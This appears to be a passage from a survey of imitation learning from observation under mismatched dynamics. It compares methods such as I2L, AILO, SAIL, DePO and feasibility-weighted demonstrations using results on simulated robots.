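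| Triple joint friction | I2L | 5,554 | 3,825 | 2,084 | 1,145 |
| | GAIfO | 2,883 | 3,858 | 876 | 380 |
| Demonstrator | | 7,500 | 6,200 | 3,700 | 4,800 |

I2L did better than GAIfO in ten of the twelve cases with different dynamics. Averaged over those twelve cases, I2L kept 76% of the return it had earned under shared dynamics, while GAIfO kept 49%. A version of GAIL that compares single states had losses similar to GAIfO's. Its return fell from 5,974 under shared dynamics to 923 with double density on HalfCheetah, and from 2,130 to 810 with triple friction on Hopper. I2L generally outscored this version of GAIL, but not on HalfCheetah under shared dynamics, where GAIL did better.

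GAIL and AIRL generally performed worse than I2L even when Gangwani and Peng gave them the demonstrator's actions. This supports the claim that those actions lose their value when the dynamics change.

Doubling Ant's density had almost no effect on I2L or GAIfO. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) learns from random experiments in the learner's environment which action causes which state change, uses this to guess the demonstrator's missing actions, and clones them. BCO worked on Ant at double density but failed nearly everywhere else, so this is an easy problem, and GAIfO's win there is weak evidence against I2L. Ant at half gravity is hard. I2L scored 1,617, far above GAIfO's 594 but only a third of what the demonstrator earned.

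The number of trajectories in the buffer mattered surprisingly little. On HalfCheetah at half gravity, a buffer with a single trajectory worked well, and one with 50 did not do much worse than the usual five. A running gait repeats, so one run of 1,000 steps contains many strides. A task with several routes to the goal might need a larger buffer, because one trajectory can show only one route.

### AILO: a surrogate built step by step

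I2L selects its surrogate from the learner's own runs. It keeps the runs closest to the recording in a buffer, and the learner imitates them. The next candidates come from the same policy, so the buffer improves only if chance variation produces a run closer to the recording.

Gangwani's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with Supervision Beyond Environmental Rewards* (2021), describes an alternative that uses the demonstrated states to generate new state-action pairs in the learner's environment. Gangwani and colleagues call this method advisor-augmented imitation learning from observations (AILO). Its advisor is a policy that takes a demonstrated state and selects the learner's action that leads closest to the demonstrator's next state.

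If q_E(s'|s) is the probability of the demonstrator's next state, a natural objective for the advisor is to maximise

E[ ln q_E(s'|s) ],

where s comes from the recording, the advisor chooses the action, and P_L determines s'. On the diagonal grid this objective is useless. Any move that the learner can make from a diagonal cell has probability zero for the demonstrator, so the logarithm is −∞ for every advisor, and a step toward the next diagonal cell looks no better than a step away from it.

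AILO therefore replaces the log-density with a score that falls gradually with distance from the recorded transitions. The score comes from a technique called random expert distillation, or RED, which estimates the support of a distribution, meaning the region where its probability is above zero. RED starts with a neural network whose random weights never change. It trains a second network to reproduce the first one's output on the recorded pairs (s,s'). The two networks agree near those pairs and tend to disagree elsewhere, since the second one had no training there. The score is

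exp( −λ ||h(s,s') − h₀(s,s')||² ),

where h₀ is the fixed network, h is the trained one, and λ is a positive constant. Perfect agreement gives 1, and growing disagreement takes the score toward 0. Gangwani and colleagues trained h on 50 transitions from Walker2d and HalfCheetah and then added noise to the next states. The score began close to 1 and fell gradually as the noise increased.

The replacement also discards how often the demonstrator made each transition, because RED estimates only whether a transition resembles something in the recording. If the demonstrator turns left 60% of the time and right 40%, the original objective favours an advisor that always turns left, while an ideal support score treats both turns as equally good. This loss hardly matters for a robot with one regular gait.

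After training and freezing the RED network, Gangwani and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Run the learner and collect its trajectories.
2. Update a reward network f(s,a), raising it on demonstrated states paired with the advisor's actions and lowering it on the learner's own pairs.
3. Improve the learner by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on f.
4. Improve the advisor, using the RED scores of the transitions that the learner has just produced.

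The simplest way to train the advisor would be to place the learner in each demonstrated state and try out different actions, but most physical systems don't allow such resets. AILO reuses the learner's trajectories instead, and gives each transition the weight

(ρ_E(s)/ρ_L(s)) × (π_a(a|s)/π(a|s)),

where π_a is the advisor's policy. Transitions count for more if they begin in states that the demonstrator visited more often than the learner, and if the advisor is more likely than the learner to choose the action. A classifier estimates the ratio of state densities. The weights can't help in states that the learner never visits, since there are no transitions to weight. In such states the advisor's choices depend on how its network generalises.

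### Why the advisor needs a learner

On the diagonal grid, the best advisor moves right or up from every demonstrated cell, which leaves it one cell away from the demonstrator's next position. If the learner could stand still, it would be √2 cells away. AILO therefore discourages the learner from waiting on each diagonal cell, whereas a method that matches only states would reward waiting there.

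After its first move, the advisor is off the diagonal, in states its training did not cover. A small error on a robot has the same effect as this forced detour. The learner, by contrast, trains on complete trajectories and has an incentive to return to the diagonal, where f is high. After training, Gangwani and colleagues ran both policies on three robots. The scores are fractions of the demonstrator's return in its own environment. "Heavy" means twice the body mass, "drag" twice the joint friction, and "light" half the gravity.

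| Robot | Heavy: advisor | Heavy: learner | Drag: advisor | Drag: learner | Light: advisor | Light: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Walker2d | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The advisor alone performs poorly on Walker2d, where the learner scores about five to seven times as high. The advisor is therefore a surrogate only in a limited sense, since it supplies good actions for individual states but its whole runs aren't worth imitating.

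AILO's target has a related weakness. The learner tries to match ρ_E(s)π_a(a|s), which combines the demonstrator's state distribution with the advisor's actions. By the flow condition, it can match this target exactly only if the advisor's actions would produce ρ_E under P_L. On the diagonal grid they can't, so the learner can't reproduce the target as a whole even though it can take each recommended action. I2L's buffer at least holds runs that the learner performed.

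### AILO against its rivals

Gangwani and colleagues compared the methods on five robots, with six random seeds per case. The recordings were short, with 50 transitions for each of the first four robots and 1,000 for Humanoid. VAIL is a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use about its input. In these tests, VAIL compared single states. The last column shows what an agent earned when trained on the task's true reward in the learner's environment.

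| Robot and change | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, heavy | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| HalfCheetah, drag | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| HalfCheetah, light | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Walker2d, heavy | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Walker2d, drag | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Walker2d, light | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
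| Hopper, heavy | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Hopper, drag | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Hopper, light | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Ant, heavy | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Ant, drag | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Ant, light | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Humanoid, heavy | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Humanoid, drag | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
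| Humanoid, light | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The averages over the fifteen cases are 0.42 for GAIfO, 0.47 for VAIL, 0.51 for I2L and 0.56 for AILO. The methods with a surrogate score higher, but by less than the 2020 results would suggest. Some of the standard deviations are also large. On Humanoid with extra friction, for example, I2L's was 0.22 around a mean of 0.33.

VAIL doesn't use a surrogate or treat dynamics specially, yet its average is only 0.09 below AILO's. Gangwani and colleagues call VAIL a stronger baseline than GAIfO. It beat GAIfO in eight cases, lost in six and tied in one, with its clearest wins on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when the learner was heavier or had stiffer joints. This fits the argument that pairs of consecutive states are harder to match when the dynamics differ. But VAIL also restricts its discriminator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect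 of matching states instead of pairs.

AILO beat I2L in eight cases, lost in five and tied in two. Gangwani and colleagues conclude that a single approach may not be enough and suggest combining the two methods, since filtering whole trajectories and recommending actions for individual states are independent ways of building a dataset for the learner.

In a further test on Walker2d, AILO and GAIfO both performed worse as the difference in mass or friction increased step by step, but AILO's performance declined more gradually.

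### The second test of I2L

The 2022 experiments include I2L, so they also partially replicate the earlier study, although both have the same first author. Both studies test halved gravity and doubled mass (doubling the density doubles the mass). The next table gives scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, again as fractions of the demonstrator's return.

| Change | I2L, 2020 | GAIfO, 2020 | I2L, 2022 | GAIfO, 2022 |
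|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half gravity | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Double mass | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

In the later study, I2L's results held up well, but GAIfO's improved so much that I2L's lead disappeared at half gravity and shrank at double mass. Gangwani and colleagues gave AILO, GAIfO and VAIL the same reinforcement learning code, and penalised steep changes in the output of their discriminators or reward networks. This penalty keeps a discriminator from separating the two agents too sharply, and may explain much of GAIfO's improvement. The cause is uncertain because the demonstrators and recordings also differed between the studies. Still, the results suggest that part of I2L's original advantage came from using a weakly regularised baseline.

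### Is the nearest reachable behaviour useful?

A low score could mean that the new environment makes the task harder for any agent, or that the learner failed to imitate. Comparing AILO with an agent trained on the true reward helps to separate these explanations. On Hopper, AILO earned about as much reward as that agent, so imitation accounted for almost none of any drop in score. On HalfCheetah it earned 77% to 85% as much, and on Walker2d 69% to 87%.

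Imitation clearly failed in some Ant and Humanoid tasks. At half gravity, Ant could earn 0.75 of the demonstrator's return with the true reward, but AILO reached only 0.02 and no method exceeded 0.13. The heavy Humanoid could earn 0.48 with the true reward, compared with 0.07 with imitation. Gangwani and colleagues report that neither AILO nor the baselines made much progress in these two cases within the training time they allowed. Good behaviour was possible under P_L in both cases, but the methods failed to find or recognise it.

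The scores of the agent trained on the true reward are not a strict upper bound, because that agent also had limited training. On Humanoid with extra friction, it scored 0.71 and AILO scored 0.78.

There is also a theoretical answer, which follows from the inequality behind I2L. The Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so we can exchange the two agents and put the task's true reward r(s) in place of f:

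E_S[r] ≥ E_E[r] − L_r·W1(ρ_E,ρ_S).

Here L_r is the slope of the true reward. The surrogate's average reward can fall short of the demonstrator's by at most this slope times the distance between their states. The surrogate is therefore useful if it is close to the demonstrator and the reward changes gradually between states. In the speed example, the demonstrator averages 4.75 metres per second and the surrogate, a steady run at 3, averages 2.91. If the reward is the speed itself, the surrogate loses 1.84 per step, which equals the distance between them. All the robots in these experiments get more reward for moving faster, so the tests favour the view that a surrogate close to the demonstrator is nearly as good.

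In many tasks, the reward changes abruptly. For example, a demonstrator might jump over a bar one metre high when the learner can jump only 0.7 metres. The learner's most similar jump would hit the bar, while a useful run would go around it. Because the reward drops suddenly at the height of the bar, its slope is so steep that the inequality gives no useful guarantee.

I2L scores whole trajectories, so in this case a learner that crashes and lies on the ground loses points for every remaining step. A detour loses points only until it rejoins the recorded path, so it may score higher, provided the learner has tried it at least once. AILO's advisor considers only the next step, so at the take-off point it favors the low jump, which leads closest to the demonstrator's next state. The learner could still choose the detour, because the rest of the recorded path offers more reward than a single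 imitated take-off, but it would have to discover the detour while f favors the jump.

The same problem can arise when the learner and demonstrator have the same body. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work on efficient imitation assumed the learner can copy its demonstrator perfectly in every state, which is often impossible in practice. They study a learner whose available policies don't include the demonstrator's, so its best imitation is again a compromise.

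*Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning* accounts for the difference in dynamics without a surrogate. It matches the demonstrator's state-action distribution directly and adds a regularisation term for the dynamics difference, which it estimates with a pair of classifiers. Its bound on the distance between the learned policy and the demonstrations depends only on how much the dynamics differ, on average, along the path of the best policy in the learner's environment, so a large difference in states that this policy never visits does not affect the bound. However, the method matches actions as well as states, so it needs a fuller recording than I2L or AILO.

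## The view that demonstrated states should guide each step as well as the whole distribution

Gangwani and colleagues suggested combining I2L's guidance on whole runs with AILO's guidance on single steps. An earlier method, SAIL, had already combined these two kinds of guidance without a surrogate. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) trains a learner to follow the demonstrated states step by step while also matching the demonstrator's state distribution over the whole run.

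### From a proposed state to an action

SAIL's local part uses two models in sequence. A state planner h, trained on the demonstrator's consecutive states, takes the current state s and proposes the next one, h(s). An inverse dynamics model I, trained on the learner's own experience, then returns the suggested action I(s,h(s)), which should lead from s to h(s).

This arrangement confines the difference in dynamics to the inverse model. Suppose again that a torque of 1 moves the learner's leg as a torque of 2 moves the demonstrator's. The planner outputs the same leg position for either robot. An inverse model trained on the learner's movements then returns a torque of 1, while one trained on the demonstrator's would return 2.

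When the dynamics differ, Liu and colleagues first train the inverse model I on transitions from the learner's random actions. A later reimplementation in *Co-Imitation* (2022) used 50,000 such steps. Random actions rarely make a robot walk, so the model starts out inaccurate in many of the states that matter, and SAIL keeps updating it as the learner practises.

The planner is a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. An encoder turns the current state into a random code, and a decoder turns the code into a prediction of the next state. Training balances accurate predictions against a β-weighted penalty for codes that stray from a fixed distribution. The randomness makes predictions for neighbouring states nearly the same, which helps a learner that has drifted slightly off course.

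For example, suppose the demonstrator moves in a straight line from (0,0) to (1,0), and the learner is at (0,0.1). If the planner still outputs (1,0) as the next state, the inverse model outputs a step of (1,−0.1), which returns the learner to the line. A model that predicted the demonstrator's action would instead output a step of (1,0), and the learner would stay 0.1 off the line.

### A reward for the whole run

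If the learner strays far from the recording, the planner has to extrapolate and may propose useless states. SAIL's global part therefore trains a critic g on the visited states, using the Wasserstein dual, and gives each transition in a run of T steps the reward

r(s,s') = (1/T) [ g(s') − E_E[g(s)] ].

Over a run, these rewards sum to the negative of the estimated Wasserstein distance. In the speed example, the sum is −1.84 for a learner that accelerates quickly to its top speed and −3.25 for one that accelerates gently.

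The critic compares single states because comparing pairs would constrain a learner with different dynamics more. Liu and colleagues recognise that the critic therefore misses order and speed, so they rely on the local part for both.

They illustrate this with a world of two states, s1 and s2. An agent can stay where it is or switch, and the demonstrator switches at every step. The version of AIRL meant to recover a transferable reward can express only rewards of the form u(s) + w(s'). Switching is the better choice in s1 only if w(s2) exceeds w(s1), and in s2 only if w(s1) exceeds w(s2), so no reward of this form can make switching the better choice in both states.

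SAIL's critic couldn't solve this problem alone either. A learner that stays or switches at random spends half its time in each state, as the demonstrator does, so the Wasserstein distance between their state distributions is already zero. Only the planner, which proposes s2 in s1 and s1 in s2, distinguishes the two behaviours.

### Joining the two parts

SAIL turns the suggested action into a probability distribution over actions, called the prior:

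p(a|s) ∝ exp( −||(a − I(s,h(s)))/σ||² ).

Actions close to the suggestion are the most likely, and σ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The policy then maximises

J(π) = L_CLIP(π) − λ D(π(·|s)||p(·|s)),

where D is the KL divergence and λ sets the weight of the local part. The first term comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

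L_CLIP(π) = E[ min( wA, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ) ], with w = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

Here A estimates how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average in that state. The clipping removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. The critic's reward affects the objective only through A, and the planner and inverse model affect it only through the KL penalty.

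Liu and colleagues use σ = 0.1. The KL divergence is then at least δ²/0.01, where δ is the distance between the policy's average action and the suggested one. The penalty is at least λ for a deviation of 0.1 and at least 25λ for a deviation of 0.5. The learner can therefore adjust the suggested torques with little penalty, but a very different action must bring a large benefit to outweigh its penalty.

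The complete procedure has five steps:

1. Train the planner on the recording and the inverse model on the learner's random transitions.
2. Train the policy to reproduce the prior.
3. Run the policy and compute the critic's reward for each transition.
4. Update the critic and the inverse model.
5. Improve the policy by maximising J, and return to step 3.

Step 2 means that the learner has a direction to move in before the critic has given it any reward.

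### Results with changed bodies

Liu and colleagues recorded demonstrations from the normal Ant and from Swimmer, a simulated jointed body that swims. These demonstrators earned returns of about 6,200 and 330, respectively. Using learners with altered bodies, they compared SAIL with three methods that use the demonstrator's actions as well as its states: behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL.

| Learner | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
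|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, altered segment lengths | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
| Swimmer, 1/20 density | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |
| Swimmer, 2.5 times the density | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| Ant, front legs shortened by a quarter | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| Ant, twice the density and gearing | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Ant, 1/10 density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |

SAIL's best result is on the heavy ant, where it kept about 90% of the demonstrator's return while cloning kept 9%. In Liu and colleagues' own figures, AIRL leads on the heavy swimmer and cloning leads on the light ant, although they say that SAIL leads in all six environments. Cloning works reasonably well when the wrong actions only make the robot less efficient, but on the heavy and short-legged ants they led to dangerous states.

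The large gaps between SAIL and the adversarial baselines on Ant are weak evidence that SAIL handles changed dynamics better, because those baselines also failed on Ant when the dynamics were unchanged. GAIL never scored above 340 on the normal ant, and AIRL's scores were all negative. AIRL worked on the normal swimmer and scored close to SAIL on two of the three altered swimmers. Several AIRL runs on the third, the lightest, broke down numerically. The comparison included no baseline that learned from states alone, so it doesn't show how SAIL would compare with GAIfO.

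The results may also vary more between training runs than the reported standard deviations suggest. For the heavy ant, the result was 5,608, with a standard deviation of only 58 over 20 trials. But a separate test of the planner on the same robot gave 4,851 with β = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues say they use.

In a harder test, an ant learned to cross a U-shaped maze from recordings of a point mass. The two bodies share only their position, so the planner proposed a position and the inverse model converted it into torques, using the ant's full 30-dimensional state. The planner supplied only a route, so the ant had to learn its own gait. After a million training steps, it reached the other side in 80% of attempts.

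### What each part contributes

The planner tests roughly indicate how much the local part achieves alone. The table shows the heavy ant's return after the policy learned to reproduce the prior, and again after full training.

| Planner | After learning the prior | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 259 | 282 |
| β = 0.15 | 1,150 | 1,503 |
| β = 0.1 | 1,219 | 5,208 |
| β = 0.05 | 988 | 4,851 |
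| β = 0.01 | 741 | 1,921 |
| β = 0.005 | 320 | 399 |
| Ordinary network | 359 | −62 |

With β = 0.1, the prior started the learner at about a quarter of its final return. The later improvement can't all be credited to the critic, since practice also improves the inverse model. The prior contributed much more when both agents had the same dynamics and 50 recordings were available. The normal ant scored 5,850 before the critic's reward took effect and 5,989 afterwards.

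The results depend heavily on β. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 cut the final return by more than two thirds. If β is very small, the planner fits the recorded states too closely and no longer corrects deviations. Someone with only a recording would struggle to choose β, because measuring the return requires the task's true reward.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from predicting states or just from using a β-VAE. They trained β-VAEs to predict actions for HalfCheetah from 50 recordings. The best of these scored 3,307, while ordinary cloning scored 4,813. A state planner with an inverse model scored 7,102 before any further training.

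To separate the effects of the two parts, one experiment trained HalfCheetah and Humanoid agents on 20 recorded demonstrations with only the critic's reward, only the KL penalty, or both. Using both worked best, and the critic's reward alone did worst. With the penalty alone, the Humanoid agent gradually got worse during training, which fits the claim that the global part, the critic's reward, corrects drift. The demonstrator and learner had the same dynamics in these tests, so the results don't show how the balance between the two parts changes when the planner proposes states that the learner can't reach.

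### When the proposed state is impossible

The planner learns only what the demonstrator did, so it can propose states that the learner can't reach. *CEIL* (2023) describes the inverse model as trained by supervised regression to predict which action produced each transition in its data. That data contains no transitions that are impossible for the learner. When the planner proposes one, the model's output depends on how the network extrapolates, and it isn't necessarily the action that ends nearest to the target.

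When the slow runner reaches 3 metres per second, the planner sets a target of 3.5, because the demonstrator went on accelerating. The inverse model has learned at lower speeds that gaining 0.5 takes full throttle. If it extrapolates this relation, it outputs full throttle again, and the learner keeps running at 3. SAIL would then avoid the repeated stopping and starting that matching pairs of states favoured.

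This method can also handle the diagonal grid. From a diagonal cell, the planner proposes the next diagonal cell. The inverse model's training data contains moves right and moves up but no diagonal moves, so the model might give each a probability of one half. Either move brings the learner closer to the proposed cell. If the planner proposes the same cell again from the learner's new position, the learner can reach it with the other move, and repeating this takes it up the diagonal in a staircase.

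Regression can fail even when the target is reachable. Suppose a robot can reverse its heading by turning 180 degrees to the left or to the right, and its data contain equal numbers of left and right turns. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average, which is no turn. Similar problems can arise for a walking robot if very different combinations of torques lead to the same pose.

A more basic difficulty is that the closest single step may not help the learner make progress. At the bar the learner can't clear, the planner was trained only on jumps, so it proposes a state in the air, and the best single step toward that state is the same low jump that AILO's advisor favours. In SAIL, the critic's reward may favour a detour, but the KL penalty still pulls the learner toward the jump. The penalty is at least 100λ for a deviation of 1 in a single motor command. So the guidance that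 helps the learner at the start can later prevent it from finding a better route.

A target several steps ahead would leave more room for detours. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) rewards the agent for getting from the first state of a recorded segment to the last. A learner that had to go around the bar could still reach a state beyond it if the segment was long enough. Another option is to train an inverse model that can also output "no action works", and to reject the demonstration when it does.

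### A planner that several bodies can share

SAIL uses the planner and inverse model to regularise a separate policy network. A different group, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Plan Your Target and Learn Your Skills*, make the two models the whole policy. Their method, decoupled policy optimisation or DePO, first draws a target state from the planner and then an action from the inverse model:

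π(a|s) = E[ I(a|s,s') ], with s' drawn from h(s'|s).

To move to a new body, one keeps the planner and trains only a new inverse model.

The planner learns partly from the recording, as in SAIL, and partly from the reward of a discriminator that compares pairs of states, as in GAIfO. Reinforcement learning adjusts the proposed state according to how changing it would affect the inverse model's action. With this signal alone, the planner can earn a high reward by proposing an absurd state, as long as the inverse model happens to output a good action.

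DePO therefore adds a second update, in the direction

E[ Q(s,a) ∇ ln h(s'|s) ],

where s' is the state that the learner actually reached and Q(s,a) is the expected return. This raises the probability of proposing states that the learner has reached through good actions. It addresses the weakness in SAIL's planner, because the targets move toward states that are possible for the body in training.

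Liu, Zhu and colleagues checked this on a grid where the demonstrator follows one path. A planner trained only on the recorded path proposed cells on it even when they weren't next to the learner's cell. The reinforcement signal without the extra update produced arbitrary targets. With the update, the planner proposed neighbouring cells, even from cells the demonstrator had never visited.

They also bound the error of a single step when everything is deterministic:

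||s' − s'_E|| ≤ LC ||h_E(s) − h(s)|| + L ||I*(s,h(s)) − I(s,h(s))||.

Here s'_E is the demonstrator's next state, h_E is a perfect planner and I* is a perfect inverse model. L limits how much the next state changes with the action, and C limits how much the output of I* changes with the target. For a runner that gains k metres per second per unit of throttle, L = k and C = 1/k, so an error of 0.1 metres per second in the target speed adds at most 0.1 metres per second to the error in the next speed. But the bound assumes the learner has an action that leads to s'_E. DePO's transfer argument also assumes that the two agents can make the same state changes, using different actions.

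The transfer tests mostly satisfy this assumption. In the more complex one, simulated robots had 80% of the original gravity and twice as many action inputs, combined through a nonlinear formula. DePO reused its planner and learned faster than GAIfO and behavioural cloning from observation, which had to start from scratch. It even learned faster than SAC with the task's true reward. The comparison covers only training on the second body, since DePO's planner had already been trained on the first. However, lower gravity makes some recorded transitions impossible. In mid-air, for instance, a robot gains downward speed at only 0.8 times the demonstrated rate, whatever its motors do.

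Liu, Zhu and colleagues used recorded motorway traffic to test one planner with three kinds of simulated vehicle: one with normal controls, one with reversed controls, and one with steering and acceleration swapped. They supplied the correct inverse models by hand. On average across the three vehicles, the shared planner crossed the recorded area without a crash in 84.2% of attempts, compared with 70.3% for separate GAIfO policies. All three vehicles can make exactly the same movements, so this shows the value of a shared planner but doesn't test it on targets a vehicle can't reach. If a frozen planner proposed an impossible state to a new body, the new inverse model would have to extrapolate, as in SAIL.

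### Planners since DePO

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Planning Immediate Landmarks of Targets for Model-Free Skill Transfer across Agents*, gives the planner a goal and extends the idea to agents with different state and action spaces. *Latent Diffusion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2025) keeps the two-model structure but uses compressed representations of states. Its planner predicts a sequence of future states, and a separately trained inverse model infers the actions between them.

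*Demo-JEPA* (2026) changes both the planner and the inverse model. Its planner takes a demonstration by another body and the learner's current observation, and predicts a future state that should suit the learner's body. The method replaces the inverse model with a world model, which predicts the results of the learner's own actions, and searches for actions that reach the predicted state. If that state is unreachable, the search can still choose the actions whose predicted outcome is nearest to it, which an inverse model trained by regression doesn't do.

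*Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026) divides the problem differently, using one model shared by all robots and a separate physical model of each robot. On flat ground, a robot's body affects what its camera sees only through the camera's motion. The shared model predicts the view from that motion, and the physical model predicts the motion from the robot's commands. Leaving a robot's own data out of the shared model's training made almost no difference, as long as the remaining data covered its camera position. Because planning runs commands through the robot's physical model, a plan can contain only motions that the model can produce.

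## The view that unreachable demonstrations should count for less

Surrogates and planners give the learner something else to aim at when it can't follow the recording. One can also change the recording itself. On this view, we estimate how well the learner could reproduce each demonstrated transition and express the estimate as a feasibility weight w between 0 and 1. The learner then matches the weighted distribution

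ρ_w(s,s') = w(s,s') ρ_E(s,s') / Σ w ρ_E,

in which impossible transitions have little or no share.

Suppose half the recordings show a jump over the bar that the learner can't clear, and half show a walk around it. A learner that tries to match the whole set will run at the bar about half the time and hit it. Giving the jumps a weight of 0 leaves only the walks, which the learner can reproduce exactly.

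The result depends on whether weights apply to single transitions or to whole recordings. The learner can perform the run-up but not the jump. If each transition is weighted separately, the run-up keeps its full weight, and the learner is still rewarded for approaching the bar. If the whole recording shares one weight, the run-up is discounted along with the jump.

### Replaying the recording

Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, weight whole recordings. They train an inverse dynamics model on the learner's random trajectories and use it to replay each recording in the learner's simulator:

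1. Place the learner in the recording's first state.
2. Use the inverse model to choose an action that should lead from the learner's current state to the demonstrator's next state. Execute it, and repeat until the recording ends.
3. Compute F, the average distance between the learner's states and the demonstrator's.
4. Set w to 1 if F is below a threshold d_min, to 0 if F is above d_max, and to (d_max − F)/(d_max − d_min) in between.

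The thresholds come from replaying the learner's own random trajectories, which are certainly feasible. d_min is the smallest replay error among them, and d_max is the largest error when a small disturbance shifts the state at every step.

The sliding scale keeps recordings that the learner can almost follow. In the speed example, the learner's top speed is 3, so its replay differs from the recording by about 1.8 on average. With d_min = 0 and d_max = 1, that recording has a weight of 0. A recording with a top speed of 3.2 would differ from its replay by at most 0.2 and have a weight of at least 0.8. The imitation algorithm then draws its training transitions with probabilities proportional to these weights.

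Cao and Sadigh also had to deal with bad demonstrations. In six of their ten test settings, 49.5% of the demonstrations came from a competent agent with different dynamics, 49.5% from a half-trained policy under the learner's dynamics, and only 1% from a good policy under the learner's dynamics. They therefore multiplied the feasibility weight by a second score, which is high when a demonstration's return is close to the best available from a similar starting state. The table shows the learner's average return in these six settings.

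| Setting | No weights | Feasibility only | Return score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, back joint disabled | 20 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
| Swimmer, front joint disabled | 12 | 0 | 150 | 167 |
| Ant, legs aligned with x-axis | −48 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
| Ant, legs aligned with y-axis | 1,152 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |
| Robot arm, simulated | −1,415 | −1,412 | −1,124 | −979 |
| Robot arm, real | −1,177 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |

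Weighting demonstrations by feasibility alone clearly helped in only one of the six settings, and in two driving tests it gave a lower return than using no weights. This is unsurprising, because a clumsy run under the learner's own dynamics is still feasible. Combining feasibility with the return score improved the average in all six settings, but a learner that has only recorded states has no returns from which to compute that score.

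### Training a policy to follow the recording

A replay can go wrong because the inverse model is inaccurate, even if the learner could have followed the recording. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, replace the inverse model with reinforcement learning. The learner starts in a recording's first state and receives a penalty at each time step equal to its distance from the demonstrator's state at that moment. After training, it follows the recording about as closely as P_L allows. The recording's weight is

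w = exp( −(G − G_min)/σ ), with G = Σ_t γ_f^t d(s_t, s_t^E),

where s_t^E is the demonstrator's state at time t, G_min is the smallest G among all the recordings, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

Cao and colleagues use a discount factor of γ_f = 0.9 because a learner that has fallen behind usually falls further behind, and without discounting all infeasible recordings would look equally bad. But with this value, the first 22 time steps carry 90% of the total weight. A deviation at time step 100 is multiplied by 0.00003, so a long recording with an impossible jump near the end can still score almost 1.

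The score is also relative, so the recording that the learner follows best always has a weight of 1, even if the learner can't follow any of them well. With a single recording, the weight is always 1 and has no effect.

Both methods compare states at the same moment, which penalises a learner that takes longer. On the diagonal grid, the demonstrator finishes in four steps, when the learner is only halfway and 2.8 cells behind. Both methods would treat this as a poor match, although the learner can reach every demonstrated cell by a staircase path. The method in *To Follow or not to Follow* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2019) instead selects the reachable states in a recording and trains the learner to reach those. On the grid, the learner could then visit all five diagonal cells at its own pace.

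Cao and colleagues tested their score on four simulated robots, using recordings mostly from agents whose dynamics were very different from the learner's. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Robot | No weights | SAIL | Replay score | Trained-policy score | Average of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 | −3 | 48 | 74 | 106 |
| Walker2d | 261 | 19 | 227 | 3,144 | 3,098 |
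| HalfCheetah | 2,444 | −603 | 2,594 | 2,831 | 3,229 |
| Hopper | 3,010 | −7 | 1,916 | 3,330 | 3,460 |

On Walker2d, the learner failed without the new score but matched the recordings' return with it. The gains on the other robots were smaller, and the advantage over the replay score was not statistically significant on Swimmer (p = 0.116) or HalfCheetah (p = 0.188). Weighting by the replay score did worse than using no weights on Walker2d and Hopper. SAIL did worst on every robot. Cao and colleagues attribute this to SAIL following the recorded states more strictly, including those that mislead the learner.

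They also trained a robot arm to put a book on a shelf without hitting the books already there. The learner had three working joints and could move only in one plane. Of the 48 recordings, 43 came from the full seven-joint arm, which could go around the stack of books as well as over it. Weighting raised both return and success rate over every baseline, with p-values below 10⁻⁶.

The extra training was cheap. On the simulated robots, scoring took about 500,000 time steps, compared with about 70 million for the imitation itself.

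### EF-GAIfO: judging by experience

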